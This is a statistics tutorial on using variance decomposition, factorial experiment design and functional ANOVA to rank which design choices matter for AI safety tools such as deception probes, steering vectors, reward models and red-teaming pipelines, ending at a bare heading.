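# Variance decomposition as a way to prioritize design choices in AI safety methods

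## What does it mean to divide a result's variance among design choices?

Variance decomposition is a family of statistical methods for dividing the spread in a set of results among the conditions that produced it. The best known is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which Ronald Fisher developed in the early twentieth century. AI safety researchers have started to apply these methods to their own tools. They build many versions of a detector or test with different design choices, then calculate how much of the variation in performance is associated with each choice.

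Researchers divide a result's variance among design choices because they cannot study every choice. A team building a detector for deceptive answers might face a dozen choices, including which model to study, which examples to train on, how to word the prompts, which layer of the network to read, and which words of the answer to include. Each has several reasonable options. The team can perhaps study only two choices closely and must take the rest from earlier work or habit, so which two it picks matters a good deal. Manufacturers have long had the same problem. NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, describes screening experiments, in which engineers use a small number of runs to cut a long list of candidate factors to between two and five.

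Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 deception detectors for much the same purpose. They varied four design choices and found that prompt wording was associated with most of the differences in accuracy. They then fixed the other three and spent the rest of the study on prompts.

### Four kinds of pipeline

A pipeline is the sequence of steps that produces and scores a safety method, from the data to the final measurement. Four common kinds produce probes, steering vectors, reward models and red-teaming results.

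A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, to predict whether a property such as deception is present. Natarajan and colleagues presented the same factual statement as a model's own answer under two instructions, one to be honest and one to deceive, and fitted a logistic regression to tell the two sets of activations apart. The main design choices are the wording of the two instructions, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens (words or pieces of words) whose activations are averaged.

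A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a behavior. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, had a language model write five pairs of opposing prompts and 100 questions for each behavior. Combining every pair with every question gave 500 differences in activations per layer, which were averaged to produce the vector. Researchers building a steering vector choose the prompts and questions, the layer at which to add the vector, the coefficient that sets its strength, and whether to read activations at the last token of the prompt or across the whole response.

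A reward model scores responses so that developers can select the best ones or train another model to produce them. Developers usually build one by training a pretrained language model on pairs of responses in which people or another model have marked the better one. They choose the starting model, the preference data, the training objective and settings such as the learning rate. The result also depends on the seed, a number that determines the randomness in a training run.

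In automated red-teaming, developers use models to look for failures in another model. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a challenger that writes the tests, a target that responds to them, and a judge that decides whether the response was a failure. The team chooses a model for each role, the starting cases, the attack strategies and the number of rounds. In *CART*, the judge's verdicts also influence which tests come next, so changing the judge can change the tests as well as the scores.

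### Factors, levels and effects

In statistics, a factor is a choice that an experiment varies, and its levels are the options tried. The outcome is the number statisticians want to explain. For a probe that detects deception, a common outcome is the AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Suppose a team tries three prompts and two layers, and trains one probe for each of the six combinations. The AUCs in this example are invented.

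| | Earlier layer | Later layer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Prompt 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

A factor's main effect is its effect averaged over the levels of all the other factors, and it can be read from the means in the margins. The mean AUC rises by 0.20 from prompt 1 to prompt 3 and by 0.02 from the earlier layer to the later one.

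The averages don't show that the later layer is better by 0.04 with prompts 1 and 2 but worse by 0.02 with prompt 3. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the two factors interact. Without an interaction, each cell would equal its prompt mean plus its layer mean minus the grand mean, so prompt 3 with the later layer would reach 0.82 + 0.73 − 0.72 = 0.83, rather than the actual 0.81.

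Sometimes an interaction is large enough to make a main effect misleading. The textbook chapter *Factorial experiments* describes an experiment on 20 lambs that tested how the time of day and a hormone-like drug affected the level of a fatty substance in the blood. The drug's main effect accounts for less than half a percent of the total variation. Yet the drug lowered the level by 8.7 units in the afternoon and seems to have raised it by 6.1 in the morning, although the evidence for the morning rise is weak. These two effects nearly cancel when averaged, and the interaction accounts for 14% of the total variation. A researcher who saw only the main effects would have had good reason to drop the drug from further study.

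The residual is the variance that the factors and interactions in the analyst's model don't account for. In machine learning, much of it comes from the random seed. It also includes any interactions the analyst left out.

### Sums of squares

The arithmetic works with squared distances from a mean. Let factor A have a levels and factor B have b levels, with n runs in each cell of the table. Then:

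SS_A = n × b × Σ (mean of each level of A − grand mean)²

SS_B = n × a × Σ (mean of each level of B − grand mean)²

SS_AB = n × Σ (cell mean − mean of its A level − mean of its B level + grand mean)²

SS_error = Σ (single run − mean of its cell)²

The bracket in SS_AB is the gap between a cell's mean and the value that the two main effects alone would predict. SS_error measures how far repeated runs of the same combination differ. If every cell holds the same number of runs, the four quantities add up exactly to the total, which is the sum of squared distances of all the runs from the grand mean:

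SS_total = SS_A + SS_B + SS_AB + SS_error

With unequal numbers of runs, the pieces no longer add up this neatly, which is one reason to plan an experiment's layout in advance.

In the invented example, n is 1 and the grand mean is 0.72. The three prompt means are 0.10 below the grand mean, equal to it and 0.10 above it, so the sum of squares for prompt is 2 × (0.10² + 0² + 0.10²) = 0.0400. The two layer means are 0.01 below and 0.01 above it, so the sum of squares for layer is 3 × (0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.0006. The four cells with prompts 1 and 2 each differ from the additive prediction by 0.01, and the two cells with prompt 3 each differ by 0.02, so the sum of squares for the interaction is 4 × 0.01² + 2 × 0.02² = 0.0012. These add up to 0.0418, which equals the sum of the six cells' squared distances from 0.72.

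### Eta squared and omega squared

The simplest variance share is eta squared, the sum of squares of an effect divided by the total:

η² = SS_effect / SS_total

Prompt therefore accounts for 95.7% of the variance, layer for 1.4% and their interaction for 2.9%. Squaring increases the difference between prompt and layer, so the sum of squares for prompt is 67 times as large as that for layer, although the prompt means span only ten times the range of the layer means.

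Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, recommends eta squared for comparing effects within one study, where all the shares have the same denominator and sum to 100%. Comparing shares between studies is harder, because the total variance depends on the design and grows as researchers vary more factors. If the choice of layer accounts for 3% of the variance in one paper and 6% in another, it doesn't necessarily matter twice as much in the second.

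Readers also have to watch for partial eta squared, which statistical software often reports by default. Its denominator is only the effect's sum of squares plus the error's, so it leaves out the variation due to the other factors. Another example in *Factorial experiments* uses hypothetical data on resin from 24 pine trees, where the factors are the shape of the hole in the trunk and whether the collector adds acid. Acid has an eta squared of 6%, which is its share of all the variation in the experiment, but a partial eta squared of 64%.

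Eta squared is also biased upward, especially for factors with many levels. Even if a factor had no effect, the means of its levels would differ a little by chance, and its expected sum of squares would be its degrees of freedom (for a main effect, the number of levels minus one) times the variance of the noise. In a balanced experiment of 200 runs where no factor had an effect, a factor with 50 levels would still show an eta squared of about 25% on average, against 0.5% for a factor with two levels. If a team tried dozens of prompts but only two layers, this bias alone would tend to make prompts look somewhat more important relative to layers.

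Omega squared is a corrected share. Writing df for the degrees of freedom and MS for a mean square, which is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, the formula for an experiment with separate runs in each cell is:

ω² = df_effect × (MS_effect − MS_error) / (SS_total + MS_error)

The subtraction in the numerator removes the contribution expected from chance. Lakens notes that the two measures usually differ little, that the bias falls as the sample grows, and that omega squared is less biased but not unbiased. The choice of measure matters most for small shares. In the resin data, the correction moves acid from 6.0% to 5.8%, but it cuts the interaction by more than half, from 1.1% to 0.5%.

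Some studies use both eta squared and omega squared. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, studied how much alignment benchmark scores depend on how an evaluator runs the benchmarks. They used eta squared to compare the share of variance due to the model with the share due to the evaluator's choices, and omega squared to break down the individual choices. They caution that the model's share depends on the three models they included. Any factor's share likewise applies only to the levels tested.

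### One run per cell

The invented example has only one run per combination, a common weakness in practice. Each cell mean is therefore that single run, and SS_error is zero however noisy the runs are. The 2.9% attributed to the interaction could be a real reversal between layers or could come entirely from the seeds. According to MathWorld's *Two-Way ANOVA*, separating an interaction from random error requires repeated runs within the cells.

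Statistics LibreTexts' *Two-Factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)* gives the standard workaround, which is to assume that the factors do not interact and use SS_AB as the error term. The error mean square in the example is then 0.0012 / 2 = 0.0006. Omega squared is 91.5% for prompt and exactly zero for layer, because the layer's mean square is also 0.0006. But this assumption rules out the possibility that the best layer depends on the prompt, which the team might want to test.

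A test devised by the statistician John Tukey can detect interaction without repeated runs, but only one pattern of it, in which the departure from additivity is proportional to the product of the two main effects. With six cells, the test has almost no power. Its statistic for the invented example is 3.0, and it would have to exceed 161.4 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Repeating the runs is more informative. Suppose the team trains every probe a second time with a new seed and the cell means don't change. If the two runs in each cell land 0.01 above and below their mean, the mean square for the interaction is six times that for error, and noise alone would produce a ratio at least that high about 4% of the time. The team would have fair evidence that the layers really do change rank. If the runs instead land 0.03 above and below the same means, the ratio is only 0.67, and noise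 alone would produce a ratio at least that high more than half the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in red-teaming. They ran each of the 49 pairings of seven challengers and seven judges once against one fixed target, and attributed 20.5% of the variation to interaction between the two roles. They state that this figure does not separate interaction from the randomness of individual runs. It is therefore best read as an upper limit on how much the pairing contributed to the variation in that matrix.

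### Significance tests and ablations

Analysts use a significance test to check whether an effect exists, meaning whether the differences between levels are larger than noise would plausibly produce. The usual statistic is the ratio of the effect's mean square to the error mean square. A small effect can pass easily if the noise is low or there are many runs. In the resin data, hole shape and acid both have p-values below 0.0001, but shape accounts for 90% of the variation and acid for 6%. Someone with time to study only one of them would want the shares, because both p-values are reported only as below 0.0001.

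Researchers can also use variance shares when a significance test would be unsound. In *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026) varied four choices about how to show microscope slides to a language model, for a total of 72 combinations. Every combination used the same slides, which violates the standard tests' assumption that runs are independent, so they used omega squared to rank the four choices and made no claims of significance. The only choice that seemed to have a large effect across the benchmarks was whether the model received all the image patches together or judged each one separately, with the answers combined by vote. They carried that choice forward to a larger experiment and treated the other patterns as exploratory.

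The follow-up resembled a machine-learning ablation, in which researchers change one choice from a fixed starting point and keep everything else the same. Weihrauch and colleagues took the standard settings from earlier work, switched only from voting to joint viewing, and gained between 2 and 12.5 percentage points on five benchmarks. Such a result is easy to understand and takes few experiments to get, but the gain may differ from another starting point. In their first experiment, on a benchmark for grading prostate cancer, voting became less accurate with larger patches while joint viewing stayed stable, so the benefit of switching depended on patch size.

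The same problem arises in the invented probe example. A team that starts from prompt 1 and the earlier layer, at 0.60, and changes one thing at a time will find that the later layer adds 0.04 and prompt 3 adds 0.23. If it adopts both changes, it might expect 0.87, but it will get 0.81, which is worse than the 0.83 from changing only the prompt. NIST reports the same mistake in industry, where many processes run at poor settings, some for years, even though engineers have optimized each factor individually.

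## How should experiments be arranged so that the effects can be separated?

Detecting interactions requires an experiment that changes more than one choice at a time. A full factorial experiment does this by running every combination of the factors' levels. Ronald Fisher argued for this design while working at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. The usual advice, as Rothamsted's director John Russell put it, was that "only one question should be asked at a time" (quoted in Speed, 1990, *Introduction to "The Arrangement of Field Experiments"*). Fisher (1926) disagreed in *The arrangement of field experiments*, writing that nature responds best to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire". Speed notes that Fisher could not then have named a single successful experiment designed on these principles.

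In *Complex Experiments* (1935), Frank Yates imagined two groups studying a new crop. One looks for the best variety, while the other tests fertilizers on the variety it expects to be best. After three years the first group recommends a different variety, and nobody knows whether the fertilizer results apply to it. Similarly, a team that chooses a layer using one prompt and then changes the prompt doesn't know whether that layer is still the best choice.

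Yates also gave a real example, in which peas received nitrogen, potash, both or neither. The total yields were 317.3 with neither, 365.1 with nitrogen, 307.5 with potash and 327.1 with both. Nitrogen therefore added 47.8 without potash but only 19.6 with it, and its main effect was the average of the two, 33.7. If one experimenter had tested nitrogen on plots that all had potash, and another had tested potash on plots that all had nitrogen, they would have rightly rejected potash but concluded that nitrogen hardly mattered. The interaction was not statistically significant, so Yates recommended the main effect as the best estimate for nitrogen.

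### Why it is cheaper to vary factors together

Factorial experiments also need fewer runs for the same precision, because every run provides information about every factor. Suppose a team has four factors with two levels each, and the noise in a single run has variance σ². It makes eight runs, arranged so that each level of each factor appears in four of them. The estimated main effect of a factor is the mean of four runs minus the mean of the other four, so its variance is

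σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2

and this holds for all four factors at once.

If the team instead changes one factor at a time, each comparison uses only the baseline runs and the runs with that one change. To estimate each effect with a variance of σ²/2, the team needs four baseline runs and four runs for each of the four changes, or 20 in total. Running the baseline six times and each change three times gives the same variance with 18 runs. Stat-Ease, which makes software for designing experiments, does the same calculation for three factors and gets 16 runs when changing one factor at a time, compared with eight for a factorial design.

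### Half fractions and aliases

A full factorial experiment with four two-level factors takes 16 runs, so the eight runs above are half of it. A standard way to choose them is to list every combination of A, B and C, marking each factor's two levels − and +, and to set D to the product of the three signs. In a probe experiment, A might be the prompt, B the layer, C the training data and D the choice of tokens.

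| Run | A | B | C | D = ABC | AB | CD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + |

To estimate an interaction between two factors, the analyst multiplies their columns and compares the runs marked + in the product with those marked −. The columns for AB and CD are identical, so the calculation gives the sum of the two interactions, and no analysis of these eight runs can separate them. Statisticians call such effects aliases.

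The full list of aliases follows from the rule D = ABC. Any column multiplied by itself is a column of plus signs, so multiplying both sides by D gives ABCD = +. Multiplying that by CD gives AB = CD, and similar steps give AC = BD and AD = BC. Each main effect is aliased with a three-factor interaction, such as A with BCD.

These aliases do little harm if the team only wants the main effects and the three-factor interactions are small, but they matter if the team wants to pick the best combination of levels. In a West Virginia University example that uses this design, the estimated main effects are 19.0 for A, 1.5 for B, 14.0 for C and 16.5 for D. The estimates for AC + BD and AD + BC are −18.5 and 19.0, and together they account for 46% of the total variance. Since B has almost no main effect, an analyst would probably attribute them to AC and AD, but that is a guess. The estimate for AB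 + CD is only −1.0, which could mean that both interactions are small or that two large ones cancel.

NIST describes two ways to resolve this. The team can run the other eight combinations, which completes the full factorial. Or it can repeat the four runs in which A is −, with A switched to +, and get separate estimates of all six two-factor interactions from a total of 12 runs. The second option needs four fewer runs, but its estimates are correlated, so the sums of squares no longer add up exactly to the total. It also leaves no runs for estimating the noise.

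Smaller fractions can have worse aliases. With three factors in four runs, each main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction. NIST's *Completely randomized designs* lists eight results for a full factorial with three factors, which can be split into two such four-run halves. The second factor's estimated effect is 16 in the first half and −13 in the second, but 1.5 across all eight runs. The estimates differ because the first and third factors have an interaction of −14.5, which the first half subtracts from the main effect and the second half adds to it. A team that ran only the first half would have put its effort into the wrong factor.

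Statisticians grade fractional designs by their resolution. In a resolution III design, main effects are aliased with two-factor interactions. In a resolution IV design, such as the eight-run design above, main effects are clear of two-factor interactions, but those interactions are aliased with one another. In a resolution V design, main effects and two-factor interactions are all clear of one another.

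### Crossed and nested factors

Two factors are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other. Factor B is nested within factor A if each level of B belongs to only one level of A. In Robertson and colleagues' steering experiment, the prompt pairs and the questions are crossed with each other, but both are nested within behaviors, so the first question about one behavior is unrelated to the first question about another.

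Layer numbers are nested within models, because layer 20 is near the end of a model with 24 layers but near the start of one with 80. Researchers can cross layer with model by using relative depth, such as halfway through, but they then assume that the same relative depth is comparable across models.

If B is nested within A, the analyst can't estimate an interaction between them, because each level of B appears with only one level of A. The sum of squares for B within A measures how far the means of B's levels lie from the mean of the level of A they belong to. According to Montana State University, when the levels of B are a random sample, the analyst should test the significance of A by dividing A's mean square by the mean square for B within A, not by the error mean square.

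Dividing by the wrong error mean square can change the conclusion. Yates described an experiment in which three varieties of oats grew on 18 plots, six for each variety. The experimenters divided every plot into four parts and gave each part a different amount of nitrogen, which produced 72 yields. The mean square for variety was 893. The error mean square was 601 between plots and 177 between parts of the same plot. Yates divided by 601, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Noise alone would produce a ratio at least that high about 27% of the time. Dividing by 177, as if all 72 yields were independent, gives a ratio of 5.0 and a probability of about 1%.

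A machine-learning team would face the same problem if it fine-tuned six models with each of three recipes and trained probes at four layers of every model. It would have 72 AUCs, but only 18 independent tests of the recipes.

Seeds can be nested or crossed. If every run has a new seed, the seeds are nested within the combinations of levels, and their effect goes into the residual. If the same five seeds produce the same five splits of the data for every combination, seed is a crossed factor, and the team can treat each split as a block. A block is a group of runs that share a nuisance condition, and grouping them lets the analyst remove that condition's effect. In NIST's example, a furnace holds only four experimental wafers at a time. Engineers comparing four dosages should put one wafer of each dosage into every furnace run, so that differences between runs affect all the dosages equally.

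For nuisance conditions that the team doesn't know about or can't control, NIST recommends running the experiment in random order. If a team tests one judge on Monday and another on Tuesday, and the provider updates the target model overnight, the team can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the update.

### Fixed and random factors

Analysts treat a factor as fixed if they care about the particular levels in the experiment, such as two training objectives that a team is choosing between. They treat it as random if the levels are a sample from a larger population, such as ten of the thousands of prompts that someone could have written. Seed is a random factor because analysts have no interest in any particular seed.

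The simplest random-effects model describes run j with prompt i as

y_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

where μ is the overall mean, a_i is the effect of the prompt and e_ij is the noise. The model assumes that the prompt effects come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_a², and the noise from one with mean zero and variance σ_e². These two variances are the variance components. A mixed model adds fixed effects. With a fixed objective i, a random prompt j and repeated runs k, it is

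y_ijk = μ + α_i + b_j + (αb)_ij + e_ijk

where α_i is the fixed effect of the objective, and the prompt, the interaction and the noise each have their own variance component.

In the simple model with n runs per prompt, the expected mean square is σ_e² + nσ_a² for prompts and σ_e² for error. Penn State's *Random Effects and Introduction to Mixed Models* therefore estimates the component for the random factor as

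σ_a² = (MS_prompt − MS_error) / n

Suppose a team trains probes with ten prompts and five seeds per prompt, and the mean squares for AUC are 0.0105 for prompts and 0.0005 for error. The variance component for prompts is then (0.0105 − 0.0005) / 5 = 0.0020. The standard deviation of AUC is therefore about 0.045 between prompts and about 0.022 between seeds.

This formula needs balanced data. For unbalanced data, or for models with several random factors, analysts usually estimate the variance components by restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the values that make the observed results most probable. It tends to underestimate the variances because it doesn't account for having estimated the fixed effects from the same data. REML avoids this by applying maximum likelihood only to combinations of the results that don't depend on the fixed effects. For N results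 with one unknown mean, maximum likelihood divides the sum of squared deviations by N, while REML divides it by N − 1. With balanced data, REML agrees with the mean-square formula unless the formula gives a negative variance.

The intraclass correlation is the random factor's component as a share of the total variance:

ICC = σ_a² / (σ_a² + σ_e²)

The intraclass correlation equals the correlation between two runs that share a prompt. In the example it is 0.0020 / 0.0025 = 0.80. Eta squared for the same data is close, at 82.5%, but it describes only these ten prompts, while the intraclass correlation is an estimate for the population of prompts. That estimate is only as good as the sample. If a language model wrote all ten prompts in the same style, the estimate doesn't apply to prompts that people write.

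A variance component estimated from few levels is also very uncertain. Even if there were no noise, the 95% confidence interval would run from about half to about 3.3 times the estimate with ten levels, and from about a quarter to about 40 times the estimate with three. This is a good reason to treat three language models as fixed and limit the conclusions to those three.

Running more seeds doesn't replace testing a wider sample of conditions. Speed criticizes Fisher for concentrating on the error within a single experiment, which in agriculture is often far smaller than the variation between years or locations. In machine learning, ten seeds on one dataset can likewise give a precise answer that doesn't hold on another dataset.

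### How much variance a useless factor explains by chance

The upward bias of eta squared follows a simple formula. Suppose that a useless factor has k levels, that there are N balanced runs, and that nothing affects the results except noise with variance σ². The k level means can vary around the grand mean in k − 1 independent ways, and each contributes σ² to the expected sum of squares. The N results can vary in N − 1 independent ways. Therefore

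expected SS_factor = (k − 1)σ²

expected SS_total = (N − 1)σ²

expected η² ≈ (k − 1) / (N − 1)

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes. With that many runs, a factor that has no effect would still explain an average of 56/1,999 = 2.8% of the variance if it has 57 levels, and 2/1,999 = 0.1% if it has three. If the noise is normal, the share for the 57-level factor would usually fall between 1.8% and 3.8%. A reported share of 3% would therefore be no evidence that a 57-level factor matters, but it would be strong evidence that a three-level factor does.

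Interactions account for more of the variance by chance because they have more degrees of freedom. The interaction between a 57-level factor and a three-level factor has 56 × 2 = 112 degrees of freedom, so it would account for about 5.6% of the variance by chance.

The chance share is smaller if other factors have real effects and the experiment is a balanced grid, because the other factors' effects then cancel out of the level means and only the noise remains. If noise makes up 30% of the total variance, the 57-level factor would explain about 0.8% by chance. But if the team assigned levels to runs at random, the other factors' effects wouldn't cancel exactly, and the chance share would return to about 2.8%.

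### The cost of full grids and the use of screening

The number of combinations in a full grid grows very quickly. Six factors need 64 runs with two levels each, 729 with three, and 4,096 with four. Running the four-level grid with three seeds would take 12,288 runs, or 2,048 GPU-hours if each run took ten minutes on one GPU. A grid this size might be acceptable for probes, which take little compute to train once the activations are stored, but few teams would have enough compute to run one for reward models.

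NIST recommends running only a fraction of the full grid once there are five or more factors. For a first screen, a team can use one of the designs that R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946. The smallest in common use tests up to 11 two-level factors in 12 runs, compared with 2,048 for the full grid. Testing all 11 leaves no runs to estimate the noise, so IUPAC's *Plackett−Burman design* suggests testing fewer factors and filling the remaining columns with dummy factors that don't correspond to any real change. The dummy factors' apparent effects show how large an effect can appear by chance.

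These designs have resolution III, and every two-factor interaction distorts the estimates of all the main effects outside it. They work only if the interactions are small compared with the main effects the team hopes to find. Such a screen would probably have dropped the drug in the lamb experiment. A resolution IV design is safer. It takes 16 runs for seven or eight factors, and two-factor interactions can't distort its estimates of the main effects, although a main effect can still be small because an interaction has canceled it.

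Screening with two levels can also miss a factor whose best level is in the middle. If a probe works equally badly at an early and a late layer but well halfway through, a screen of only those two layers will show no effect of layer. NIST suggests adding runs with every numerical factor at its middle setting. These runs can reveal that some factor has a curved effect, but not which one. Prompts and datasets have no middle setting, and two prompts are a poor sample of all the possible ones. For three factors with five levels each, a team can use a Latin square, which pairs every level of each factor with every level of the others exactly once. It takes 25 runs instead of 125, but again assumes that the factors don't interact.

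A team with seven candidate choices could start with a 16-run resolution IV screen and use two seeds per combination, for 32 runs. If two choices stood out, it could cross five levels of one with four levels of the other and use five seeds per combination, for another 100 runs. The total of 132 runs is close to the 128 needed to run a full two-level grid of all seven choices once. The second stage would estimate the interaction between the two choices separately from the noise, at more than two levels of each. Teams that already have a large but irregular collection of runs, such as from a random search, can instead fit a surrogate model, which predicts the outcome for combinations they never ran.

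## How do functional ANOVA and other importance methods use irregular collections of runs?

Teams often want variance shares for runs they already have. Tuning a probe or a reward model may produce results for hundreds of configurations (combinations of levels), but these rarely form a balanced grid. Random search picks configurations by chance, while Bayesian optimization uses earlier results to choose the next configuration, so its runs cluster around settings that looked promising early on. Some levels may appear in hundreds of runs and others in two or three, and the sums of squares no longer add up to the total.

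Functional ANOVA handles irregular collections of runs by fitting a surrogate model to them and then decomposing the variance of the model's predictions over all possible configurations. Most of the research concerns hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate, but the mathematics is the same for the choice of a prompt or a layer.

### Marginals and Sobol indices

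Let θ be a configuration of n factors and f(θ) its outcome. Functional ANOVA writes f as a sum with one term for every subset U of the factors:

f(θ) = Σ f_U(θ_U)

Here θ_U means the levels of the factors in U. Two factors give four terms: a constant, one term for each factor, and one for their interaction.

The terms come from marginals. The marginal a_U(θ_U) is the average outcome when the factors in U stay at θ_U and all the others range over every possible value with equal weight. The constant term is the overall mean, and every other term is a marginal minus all the terms for smaller subsets:

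f_U(θ_U) = a_U(θ_U) − Σ f_W(θ_W), for every W smaller than U and contained in it

If V_U is the average of f_U² over all values of θ_U, the variances add up exactly:

V = Σ V_U, over every subset except the empty one

The share of a factor or an interaction is V_U / V. On a complete grid with one run per cell, this gives the same shares as sums of squares. For the six invented AUCs in the prompt and layer example, the shares are again 95.7% for prompt, 1.4% for layer and 2.9% for the interaction.

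Sobol indices, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, summarize these shares for each factor. The first-order index counts only the factor's own term. The total index adds every interaction that includes the factor:

first-order index of i = V_i / V

total index of i = (sum of V_U over every U that contains i) / V

Suppose f = 2x + y + 3yz, where the three inputs vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The overall mean is zero. The marginal of x is 2x and the marginal of y is y, because the other terms average to zero. The marginal of z is zero, because y averages to zero. The marginal of y and z together is y + 3yz, and subtracting y leaves an interaction of 3yz. A uniform variable on this range has a variance of 1/3, so V_x = 4/3, V_y = 1/3, V_yz = 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, and the total variance is V = 8/3.

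| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x | 50% | 50% |
| y | 12.5% | 50% |
| z | 0% | 37.5% |

The total indices add up to more than 100% because the interaction is counted for both y and z. Knowing x and y exactly would still leave 37.5% of the variance on average, so z matters even though its first-order index makes it look useless, as the main effect did for the drug in the lamb experiment. A low total index is therefore a much safer reason to drop a factor than a low first-order index.

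### Shares from a random forest

Hutter, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2014), in *An Efficient Approach for Assessing Hyperparameter Importance*, showed how to do this calculation when the surrogate is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many regression trees. A regression tree repeatedly splits the space of configurations, one factor at a time, so each leaf is a box in that space. The tree predicts a single number for all the configurations in a leaf.

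Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tree for a new set of probes has three leaves. There are three prompts, and the layer's relative depth runs from 0 to 1.

| Leaf | Prompts | Relative depth | Share of the space | Predicted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | any | 1/3 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | below 0.25 | 1/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | 0.25 or more | 1/2 | 0.70 |

With prompt 1, a quarter of the depths fall in leaf 2 and the rest in leaf 3, so the marginal for prompt 1 is 0.25 × 0.58 + 0.75 × 0.70 = 0.67. Prompt 2 has the same marginal, and prompt 3 has 0.82. The overall mean is 0.72, so V_prompt = (0.05² + 0.05² + 0.10²) / 3 = 0.0050. The marginal for depth is 0.66 below a depth of 0.25 and 0.74 above it, so V_depth = 0.25 × 0.06² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 0.0012. The variance of the three predictions, weighted by the size of each leaf, is 0.0068. Subtracting V_prompt and V_depth leaves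 0.0006 for the interaction. The shares are about 73.5% for prompt, 17.6% for depth and 8.8% for the interaction.

The weights come from the sizes of the boxes, not the number of runs in them. Even if the search used prompt 3 in 90% of its runs, prompts 1 and 2 would still make up two thirds of every average over prompts, but their predicted AUCs would depend on very few runs.

Hutter and colleagues repeat the calculation for every tree and report the mean and standard deviation of each share. The shares are exact for a given tree, and the time to compute each marginal grows linearly with the number of leaves. Interactions take longer in total because there are many more of them than single effects. For CPLEX, an optimization program with 76 hyperparameters, the single effects on one benchmark took 143 seconds and the pairwise interactions took six hours.

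They first tested the method on a topic model, for which they had results from a complete grid of 288 configurations. A forest fitted to 100 of these, chosen at random, gave marginals close to the true ones. Batch size accounted for 65% of the variation in how well the model predicted text, and its interaction with the forgetting rate, which sets how quickly older data lose influence, accounted for another 18%. For running time, the forgetting rate accounted for 54% of the variation and batch size for only 21%. A team that cares about both accuracy and running time therefore needs a separate analysis for each.

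The paper is best known for finding that a few hyperparameters explain most of the variation in performance. In Auto-WEKA, a system with 768 hyperparameters, the choice of model class alone explained between 31% and 58% of the variation on the five datasets in the main results. Across 16 combinations of solver and benchmark, the effects of individual hyperparameters together explained between 20% and 88%, and pairwise interactions explained up to 45%. The finding comes from the learning algorithms and solvers of 2014, so it is a precedent for probes and reward models but does not provide evidence about them.

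Hutter and colleagues also searched only the important hyperparameters, three of eight for a neural network and ten of 76 for CPLEX. These searches found good configurations, often faster than searches over all the hyperparameters. However, they had used data from a full search to choose which hyperparameters to include, so a team without such data wouldn't save that time.

### Importance on 100 datasets

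A search on one dataset can't show whether the same hyperparameters matter on another. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2018) applied functional ANOVA separately to 100 classification datasets, using 250,195 runs that took 3,184 CPU-days. The same few hyperparameters were usually the most important. For random forests, they were the minimum number of examples in a leaf and the number of features considered at each split. The exceptions included six datasets on which the most important choice was whether to train each tree on a resampled version of the data.

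To check these rankings without using variance, the researchers ran random searches that tuned every hyperparameter except one, reasoning that leaving out an important one should hurt performance the most. In early trials they held the untuned hyperparameter at a single value, but if that value happened to be good, an important hyperparameter looked unimportant. They therefore repeated the search with the hyperparameter fixed at different values across its range, ten if it was numerical, and averaged the results. The rankings agreed with those from functional ANOVA.

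Like functional ANOVA, the check has the weakness of giving full weight to values nobody would use. The minimum leaf size was among the most important hyperparameters for random forests, but the best configurations nearly always had small leaves. Van Rijn and Hutter point out that their method flags such a hyperparameter as important even though it has a good default and might not need tuning.

### When terrible configurations dominate

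Because variance squares each run's distance from the mean, a few very bad runs can account for most of the variance. If 999 runs have a variance of 1 and one more run is 100 units worse than their mean, that run contributes about 91% of the total variance.

Klein and Hutter (2019), in *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization*, trained a small neural network in all 62,208 configurations of a grid, four times on each of four datasets, so they didn't need a surrogate. On a protein structure dataset, the learning rate accounted for more of the variance than any other single hyperparameter, but the shares for single hyperparameters and pairs were all small. A few combinations of several hyperparameters had produced enormous errors, and functional ANOVA attributed most of the variance to interactions among three or more.

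The results were different near the best configuration. Doubling its learning rate, the smallest step on the grid, raised the error by only 0.7%, while changing the activation function in the first layer raised it by 40%.

Hutter and colleagues had already suggested capping the results before fitting the forest to address this problem. Every configuration worse than some threshold, such as the default's performance, gets the threshold value. On the CPLEX benchmark that took six hours, capping at the default cut the share of variance explained by single effects from 55% to 5%, because most of the original variance had come from hyperparameters that were best left at their defaults.

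But capped shares still depend on how much of the space is bad. *PED-ANOVA* (Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter, 2023) shows this with the function x², where lower is better and the cap is 1. If x ranges from −10 to 10, the capped function has a variance of 0.049. If x ranges from −100 to 100, the variance is 0.005, although the good region between −1 and 1 hasn't changed. A hyperparameter can therefore seem less important just because its range is wider.

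### PED-ANOVA

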